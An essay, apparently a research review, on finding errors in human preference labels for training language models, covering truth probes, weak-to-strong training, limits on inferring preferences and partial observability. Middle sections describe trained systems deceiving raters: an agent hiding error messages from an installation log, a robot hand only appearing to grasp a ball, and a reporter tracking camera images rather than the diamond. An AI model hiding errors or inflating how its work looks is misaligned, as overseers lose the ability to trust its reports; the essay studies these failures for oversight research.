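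*Represented but misread* (2026) also suggests that fine-tuning can change a model's answers while leaving its representation of the truth intact. It tested statements that a city is not in a certain country. Probes perfectly separated the true statements from the false ones in two base models, but one model's answers barely reflected the difference and the other's tended to be backwards. Fine-tuning on example answers corrected both models' answers, and the probes remained perfect. This makes it more plausible that training on wrong labels could make a model's answers worse without damaging its representation. However, the fine-tuning in this experiment improved the answers, and training that makes them worse may affect the representation differently.

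Sometimes a developer doesn't need a probe, because the model's output scores carry much of the same information. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, tested a model with 0.6 billion parameters on whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Its output was "yes" every time, although half did not. A probe separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUC of 0.964, while the gap between the model's output scores for "yes" and "no" had an AUC of 0.887. The gap varied with validity, but "yes" always scored higher, so the answer never changed. Moving the cut-off between "yes" and "no" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a related model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's AUC was only 0.008 higher than that of the output scores.

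A sensible way to check labels is therefore to compare them with the model's output probabilities first, and to train a probe only if the probabilities seem uninformative. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) raises a different doubt. Its probes recovered the correct sum when the model had answered wrongly, but they may have learned to do the addition themselves. This undermines the claim that the model represented the right answer. It matters less to a developer who wants to find wrong labels, because a correct sum exposes a wrong label whether the model or the probe computed it.

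### Training a strong model on weak labels

A different approach is to train on the flawed labels and hope the model's own knowledge overrides the errors. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with a weak model in place of human raters. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those labels. The strong model consistently did better than its teacher. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the performance gap between that teacher and a GPT-4 trained on correct labels. Adding a loss term that encouraged confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. Results were much poorer for reward modelling, the task closest to learning from human preferences.

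Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, explain mathematically which of the teacher's errors the student learns. They consider a simple student that finds the closest fit to the labels among the patterns it can represent. The teacher's error splits into a part $e_{\parallel}$ that the student can represent and a part $e_{\perp}$ that it can't. If $A$ is the squared error that the student would have with perfect labels, then

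$$\text{teacher's error} = \|e_{\parallel}\|^2 + \|e_{\perp}\|^2, \qquad \text{student's error} = A + \|e_{\parallel}\|^2.$$

The student filters out $e_{\perp}$ and learns all of $e_{\parallel}$. In one example, the teachers' average squared error is 5 in each of two situations, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. Fine-tuning a whole language model is more complicated, but the implication for tone is discouraging, because any capable language model can represent a preference for confident answers and so can learn that error in full.

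Burns and colleagues anticipated this difference between their experiment and real supervision. A strong model may not already represent a small model's peculiar mistakes, but it has read a lot of human writing and can probably predict human mistakes well, so a human supervisor may be easier to imitate. The strong models had also read many correct human answers before the experiment, which may have made the right answer easier to recover than it would be on questions nobody has answered.

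Later work also finds that some of the teacher's errors persist. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a remaining gap between students trained on weak labels and those trained on correct ones, and frames the problem as finding which weak labels to trust. In the theoretical model of *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), ordinary training on weak labels does not converge on the correct answers. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka et al., 2025) found that the strong model often did worse than its weak teachers when the data changed between training and testing. Learning how much weight to give each of several teachers helped considerably.

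The highest scores come from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues had Claude agents search for better methods. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion, and the task was to predict preferences between chatbot responses. The best human-tuned method recovered 23% of the gap, while the agents' best recovered 97%.

One of the agents' methods, which recovered 93%, closely resembles looking for disagreements between labels and a truth probe. It trains a CCS probe on the strong model's activations and gives very little weight to any weak label that conflicts with the probe's output. The method has several other components, so the probe may account for only part of the result. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the correct labels guided their search even though the agents never saw those labels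 directly. A developer with only flawed labels would not have this feedback. Wen and colleagues tried a different method, which had recovered 78%, on the production data and training system for Claude Sonnet 4. It improved the result by only half a percentage point, which was within the margin of error.

The probe method could also go wrong on human labels. It decides which side of the probe means "better" by picking the side that agrees with most of the labels. In the geographer's dataset, a probe that detected tone would agree with most labels, and the method would discount the rest, which are mostly correct.

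### When every context contains the error

In the experiment with Alice and Bob, the model has a reason to keep the right answer because half of its task depends on it, and the name in the prompt indicates when to use it. Raters who prefer a confident tone label every subject, and no keyword marks their mistakes. On pairs where the tone is misleading, training may hardly ever reward the correct answer. The experiment also includes prompts on which every label is correct, which can be used to train the probe. A developer can approximate these with easy questions, such as the capital of France, but the resulting probe may not work on harder ones, such as the capital of Vanuatu.

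In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of errors without a clean context by teaching language models false facts. They generated 40,000 documents that treated a false claim as true, mixed them with the same amount of ordinary web text, and trained a 70-billion-parameter model on the mixture. For most of the claims, a probe they had trained on general knowledge usually classified the false version as true and the real fact as false. The exceptions were the most blatant falsehoods, such as a different law of gravity.

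In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues taught a smaller model 20 false facts and 20 true ones. They trained probes on correct labels for all the subjects except one, then tested them on that one. The probes identified most of the false facts, but missed all of those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about conceivable earlier events. Some of the probes' success may have come from the style of the documents, which used more words of surprise than ordinary text.

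On this evidence, plausible falsehoods like Luganville are the most likely to replace the truth. But the documents repeated one claim thousands of times, whereas preference labels reward a confident tone across many subjects, and Vanuatu may come up only once. A model can fit such labels by learning a single bonus for confidence, without changing what it represents about any capital. Its knowledge is therefore more likely to survive training on biased preference labels than training on documents that contradict it. To test this directly, researchers would have to train a model on preference pairs with the same bias in every context, fit a probe on easy facts, and check the probe's answers on hard ones against an atlas.

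A developer who only wants to find wrong labels can avoid part of the uncertainty by probing the model from before preference training, since the labels cannot have altered it. But that model learned from human writing, so a misconception that the raters share with most of the internet may also be in its activations.

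## Which errors can neither approach detect?

Comparing the labels with a language model's activations won't expose a misconception that the raters and the model share. Repair and inspection also both miss other errors, for different reasons. In each case, at least two explanations fit the data equally well, and a developer needs evidence from another source to choose between them.

### Choices do not separate wants from mistakes

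Suppose a rater picks the more confident answer every time. Two explanations predict all of these choices:

- The rater wants confident answers and always picks the one they want.
- The rater wants hedged answers and always picks the one they don't want.

Suppose a rater always picks confident answers over hedged ones. One explanation is that the rater prefers hedged answers but chooses wrongly every time. This is absurd, but no number of further choices would count against it. Further choices also wouldn't count against a more plausible explanation, that the rater wants correct answers and takes confidence as a sign of correctness.

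Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The observed behaviour is then

$$\pi = p(R).$$

For any behaviour $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. One such planner produces $\pi$ whatever the reward is. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function. The possible harm is large, because whatever an AI system does on the person's behalf, under some reward function it falls short of the best result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

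When explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation. By this measure, the absurd explanation is about as simple as its opposite, because two minus signs turn one into the other. Other useless explanations are also short, such as that the person wants nothing and acts by reflex, or wants only to do exactly what they do. A program for either needs little more than a description of the behaviour. The explanation that people would find reasonable also has to specify each bias and its strength, for example that irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

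"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" conjectures that the reasonable explanation of human behaviour is probably longer than the useless ones. One objection is that real wants and biases, however complicated, might still be the shortest way to generate that behaviour. Another is that the same reasoning would stop physicists from using simplicity to separate the laws of nature from the universe's starting conditions. A possible reply is that physicists mostly need to predict events, whereas a developer who can predict every label still has to decide which ones to correct. The paper's argument from two minus signs is more secure because it doesn't depend on the conjecture. It shows that negating both a person's assumed wants and the way they act on them leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged and adds almost no length to the explanation.

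Solving this problem requires assumptions about people. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) first assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This is not enough alone, since someone could always do the opposite of what they want. They therefore also assume either that people come close to getting what they want, or that the developer knows what people want in some of the tasks.

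They tested both versions on simulated people who moved around a grid with biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. Learning the bias from data could give better estimates of what the people wanted than assuming the wrong bias. However, it required a neural network that imitated planning, and the network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) studies the reverse approach, influencing raters so that their choices fit the model developers already assume.

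A known bias can make a person's preferences easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole regardless of which of two rewards they prefer, while an optimist risks the hole to reach the preferred one.

For factual questions, developers can usually supply the missing assumption, because they want raters to prefer correct answers. They can then measure how far the raters fall short of this by having an expert label a sample of hard pairs. For a question about how to comfort a grieving friend, no expert can say what the rater wanted, so the theorem is a much more serious obstacle.

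### Raters who cannot see what happened

Even raters who want the right thing and reason well may reward the wrong behaviour if they can't see all of it. In an early experiment, people watched a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but appeared to be grasping it, and they approved.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what training learns from such feedback. Let $s$ be what really happened, $o(s)$ what the rater saw, and $B(s' \mid o)$ the probability that a rater who saw $o$ gives to each possible course of events $s'$. If $G$ is the true value of events, the reward that training learns is

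$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o(s))\,G(s').$$

Suppose that training produces behaviour that looks as good as possible to the rater but isn't truly the best, and that the truly best behaviour looks less good. Lang and colleagues prove that, compared with the truly best behaviour, the trained behaviour must then have at least one of two faults. It may lead raters to overestimate it more, which they call deceptive inflation. Or it may lead raters to underestimate it less, but in a way that makes the actual results worse, which they call overjustification. Their example of overjustification is a student who spends a whole meeting proving that last week's work was thorough and leaves no time to plan the next step. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater. The result also applies to DPO.

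A developer who knew what raters believe could try to correct for it, but this works only in some cases. In one example, an AI agent installs software and the rater sees only a log. The agent can hide error messages, and a successful installation leaves the same log either way. The developer can therefore learn only an average of the two outcomes' values from the rater's choices. If the rater thinks both outcomes are equally likely and the average is 6, the values could be 6 and 6, or they could be 2 for installing without hiding errors and 10 for installing while hiding them. Even a developer who knew the rater's beliefs exactly could still reward the agent for hiding errors.

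In another example, the log shows nothing both when an installation succeeds and when the agent skips it. Knowing the rater's beliefs resolves the ambiguity here. In the model, the value of events is the sum of the rewards for each state along the way, so any change to the rewards that shifts value between the two outcomes also changes some of the rater's choices.

Lang and colleagues simulated two versions of each example. Standard training found the best behaviour in none of the four, while training that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three. One of those successes was in the example where the ambiguity remains, and they attribute it to luck. They also prove that when no ambiguity remains, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the reward.

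*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a rater's beliefs in terms of features, because nobody can list the rater's beliefs about every possible course of events. In the paper's example, the features that matter in a piece of code are a security vulnerability, a syntax error, simplicity and validity. A rater scores four pieces of code and misses the one vulnerability they contain. Because the rater never believed a vulnerability was present, the feedback is consistent with the rater assigning any value to vulnerabilities, even a positive one.

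A developer can solve the problem by adding code in which the rater does notice a vulnerability. If the rater gives 2 points to code that seems valid and −3 to valid code with a noticed vulnerability, a vulnerability must be worth −5 points. The developer can then apply that value to a vulnerability that the rater missed. Similarly, raters who reject a wrong capital for France reveal that they value correctness, and a developer could apply that value to answers about Vanuatu's capital. But this works only for faults that raters sometimes notice.

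This also requires something that can recognise the faults that raters miss. Lang and Forré suggest using a capable model's activations to represent what is true of a response. They would represent what the rater believes by prompting the same model to think like a typical human evaluator, or by using an earlier, less capable version. A developer would fit a reward to the raters' feedback using the features that represent the rater's beliefs, then apply it to the features that represent the truth. They call this speculative because a prompt may change a model's answers without changing what its activations represent.

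The more reliable remedy is to let some raters see everything. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing a few of these raters' expensive labels with many cheap ones. If nobody can check everything at the time, later outcomes, such as whether the software still runs after a week, may provide the evidence.

### A feature for truth or for what people believe

People who can see a system's inner workings still need assumptions to interpret them. In an online discussion with Armstrong, Steven Byrnes guessed that Armstrong would consider even a perfect model of the human brain unhelpful without a rule for reading beliefs, preferences and biases from it. Someone who inspects a reward model likewise needs a way to decide what each feature means.

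A developer of SHIFT, the technique that found a classifier relying on gender, has described a case where current methods may be unable to tell what a classifier relies on. Like the two reporters in the ELK problem, two classifiers agree on every statement that people can reliably judge, but one relies on whether a statement is true and the other on whether smart people think it is. An autoencoder might find the feature that each classifier uses. But researchers name a feature by looking at the passages that activate it, and on statements that people can judge, both features are active on the same passages, so telling the features apart is as hard as telling the classifiers apart by their behaviour.

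The developer suggests that researchers could interpret a feature by its role in the network, meaning which other features activate it and which ones it affects. A feature for human opinion might, for example, depend on features for how popular a claim is. In the discussion that followed, one participant similarly suggested that it would be a warning sign if a classifier used the questioner's intelligence to decide what was true.

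The other proposal is to start with problems where a bad model has to represent something plainly suspicious. Suppose a model is supposed to report whether a diamond is still in a vault. If it instead reports whether the cameras show a diamond, its output must always depend on features that represent the cameras. Someone inspecting the model could notice this without first working out how a network represents truth. For human supervision, the equivalent would be a reward model whose scores depend on features that represent the rater, such as what the rater is likely to know.

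A commenter questioned whether SHIFT had worked without data that separated gender from profession, because the researchers had trained and interpreted their autoencoders on general text, which contains plenty of male nurses. SHIFT's developer replied that some features were active only on female pronouns, and that this was visible in the original data. That data could not rule out a feature for female pronouns that refer to nurses, but it would be strange for a network to learn one. The developer accepted that such possibilities might be harder to dismiss in larger models with subtler behaviour. Another commenter suggested training several classifiers to rely on different information and keeping the best, but choosing the best would still require correct labels for cases where the classifiers disagree.

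Labels can separate truth from common opinion only if they come from questions that well-informed people get wrong, and a random check may rarely include such questions. The person checking the answers must also not share the common opinion, so an atlas, a measurement or a later event is better evidence than another well-read judge.

### A property that never varies within a pair

Some rater preferences leave no evidence in the labels. If a developer collects both responses in every pair from a model that always sounds confident, the bonus raters give for confidence cancels out, as it did when both answers about Vanuatu had the same tone. A bonus of any size fits the labels equally well. Repair can't help, because the raters' preference hasn't caused any wrong labels. Inspection may find that the reward model scores hedged responses low or high, but these labels didn't cause that. Christian,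 Thompson and colleagues found that reward models keep some of the preferences of the language model they start from, so the score for hedging may come from that model.

A similar problem arises when two properties always vary together. If every confident response is also the shorter one, the labels determine only the sum of the two bonuses. A total of 1.5 points could come entirely from confidence, entirely from brevity, or from 3 points for confidence and −1.5 for brevity, which would mean raters like longer answers. An autoencoder might merge the two properties into one feature, so inspection may not separate them either.

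New pairs can settle both cases. A developer can measure the bonus for confidence by asking raters to choose between a plain and a hedged version of the same answer, both the same length. If the bonus is 1.5 points, raters would pick the plain version 82% of the time, so 30 pairs would probably be enough to show a clear preference. Experts can judge separately whether the hedge was warranted.

It is hard to know which properties to vary. Collecting responses from many different models makes it less likely that an important property never varies, but no dataset varies every property. If nobody considered a property, the only evidence about it may come after the model is released. For example, OpenAI began to look for verbal habits such as mentioning goblins partly because users had complained about the model's manner.

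### A pattern that may not be a mistake

Now suppose that the property does vary and the developer has found that raters usually choose the confident answer. This could be a mistake or a matter of taste, but it could also be good reasoning from limited knowledge. In the geographer's dataset, the confident answer is correct in 60% of pairs. A rater who knows no capitals will be right 50% of the time by guessing and 60% of the time by always choosing the confident answer, which is the best they can do using tone alone.

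Such a rater has acted reasonably, but a language model trained on the labels will still learn to state guesses confidently. Better training for raters would fix this only if it taught them enough geography to check the answers.

People also disagree about what counts as irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research by Slovic and Tversky on the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles. Participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the choices. So a developer who marks a pattern as a bias is sometimes taking a side in a disagreement about what is rational.

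A written rule can make that decision explicit, but the decision may still be a poor one. The annotation guidelines in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) distinguish objective problems, such as factual errors and dangerous advice, from personal preferences, such as "I don't like your tone." That is sensible for a complaint about style, but a rater who chose the Luganville answer for its tone has also endorsed a false statement.

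A developer could separate these explanations by using evaluators whose errors are unrelated to the suspected cause, for example by rewriting both answers in the same tone and showing them to new raters. With the earlier bonuses, 62% of the original raters chose the confident wrong answer about Vanuatu. Only 27% of the new raters would choose it, so most of its support came from tone. If the new raters didn't know any capitals, they would split evenly, which would show that tone mattered but not which answer is right.

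Developers can also show raters the correct answer and ask whether they would change their choice. Raters who would change it made a mistake by their own standards, while the rest may truly prefer the tone. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) analyses the value of such questions for an AI agent that serves one user. If the agent never asks, its errors grow in proportion to the number of ambiguous requests. If it asks $k$ questions, each with $m$ possible answers that divide the remaining possibilities evenly, its chance of error on a request is at most $m^{-k}$, so two yes-or-no questions reduce it to a quarter or less. That bound assumes accurate answers, but people may not know why they chose as they did.

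### Removing the evidence one piece at a time

The same bias can be easy or impossible to detect, depending on what other information is available. Suppose raters compare pairs of answers to questions about capital cities. Each pair has one confident answer and one hedged answer, and the two are equally likely to be correct. Raters give 1 point for correctness and 1.5 for confidence. Five raters label each pair, and apart from this shared bias their errors are independent. The language model knows the capitals, and the developer can look them up in an atlas. Each row of the table adds one change to those above it.

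| Change | Evidence of the bias that remains |
|---|---|
| None | The atlas shows that raters are wrong 62% of the time when the hedged answer is correct and 8% when the confident one is |
| Nobody opens the atlas | Votes sorted by tone fall into two groups, with 92% for the confident answer in one and 62% in the other |
| Only one rater labels each pair | A truth probe disagrees with many labels, mostly where the rater chose the confident answer |
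| The model doesn't know the capitals | The confident answer wins 77% of the time |
| Both answers in every pair are equally confident | None |

The developer can see the pattern from the 77% figure alone but can't tell whether it is an error. Raters who never make a mistake would produce the same figure if confident answers were correct 77% of the time. Checking the answers against the atlas would settle the question, because it would show that confident answers are correct only half the time.

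After the last change, even the atlas wouldn't reveal the bias. It would show that 27% of labels are wrong, but none of those errors would be related to tone. To find the bias, the developer would first have to think of testing tone, then collect new pairs in which it differs.
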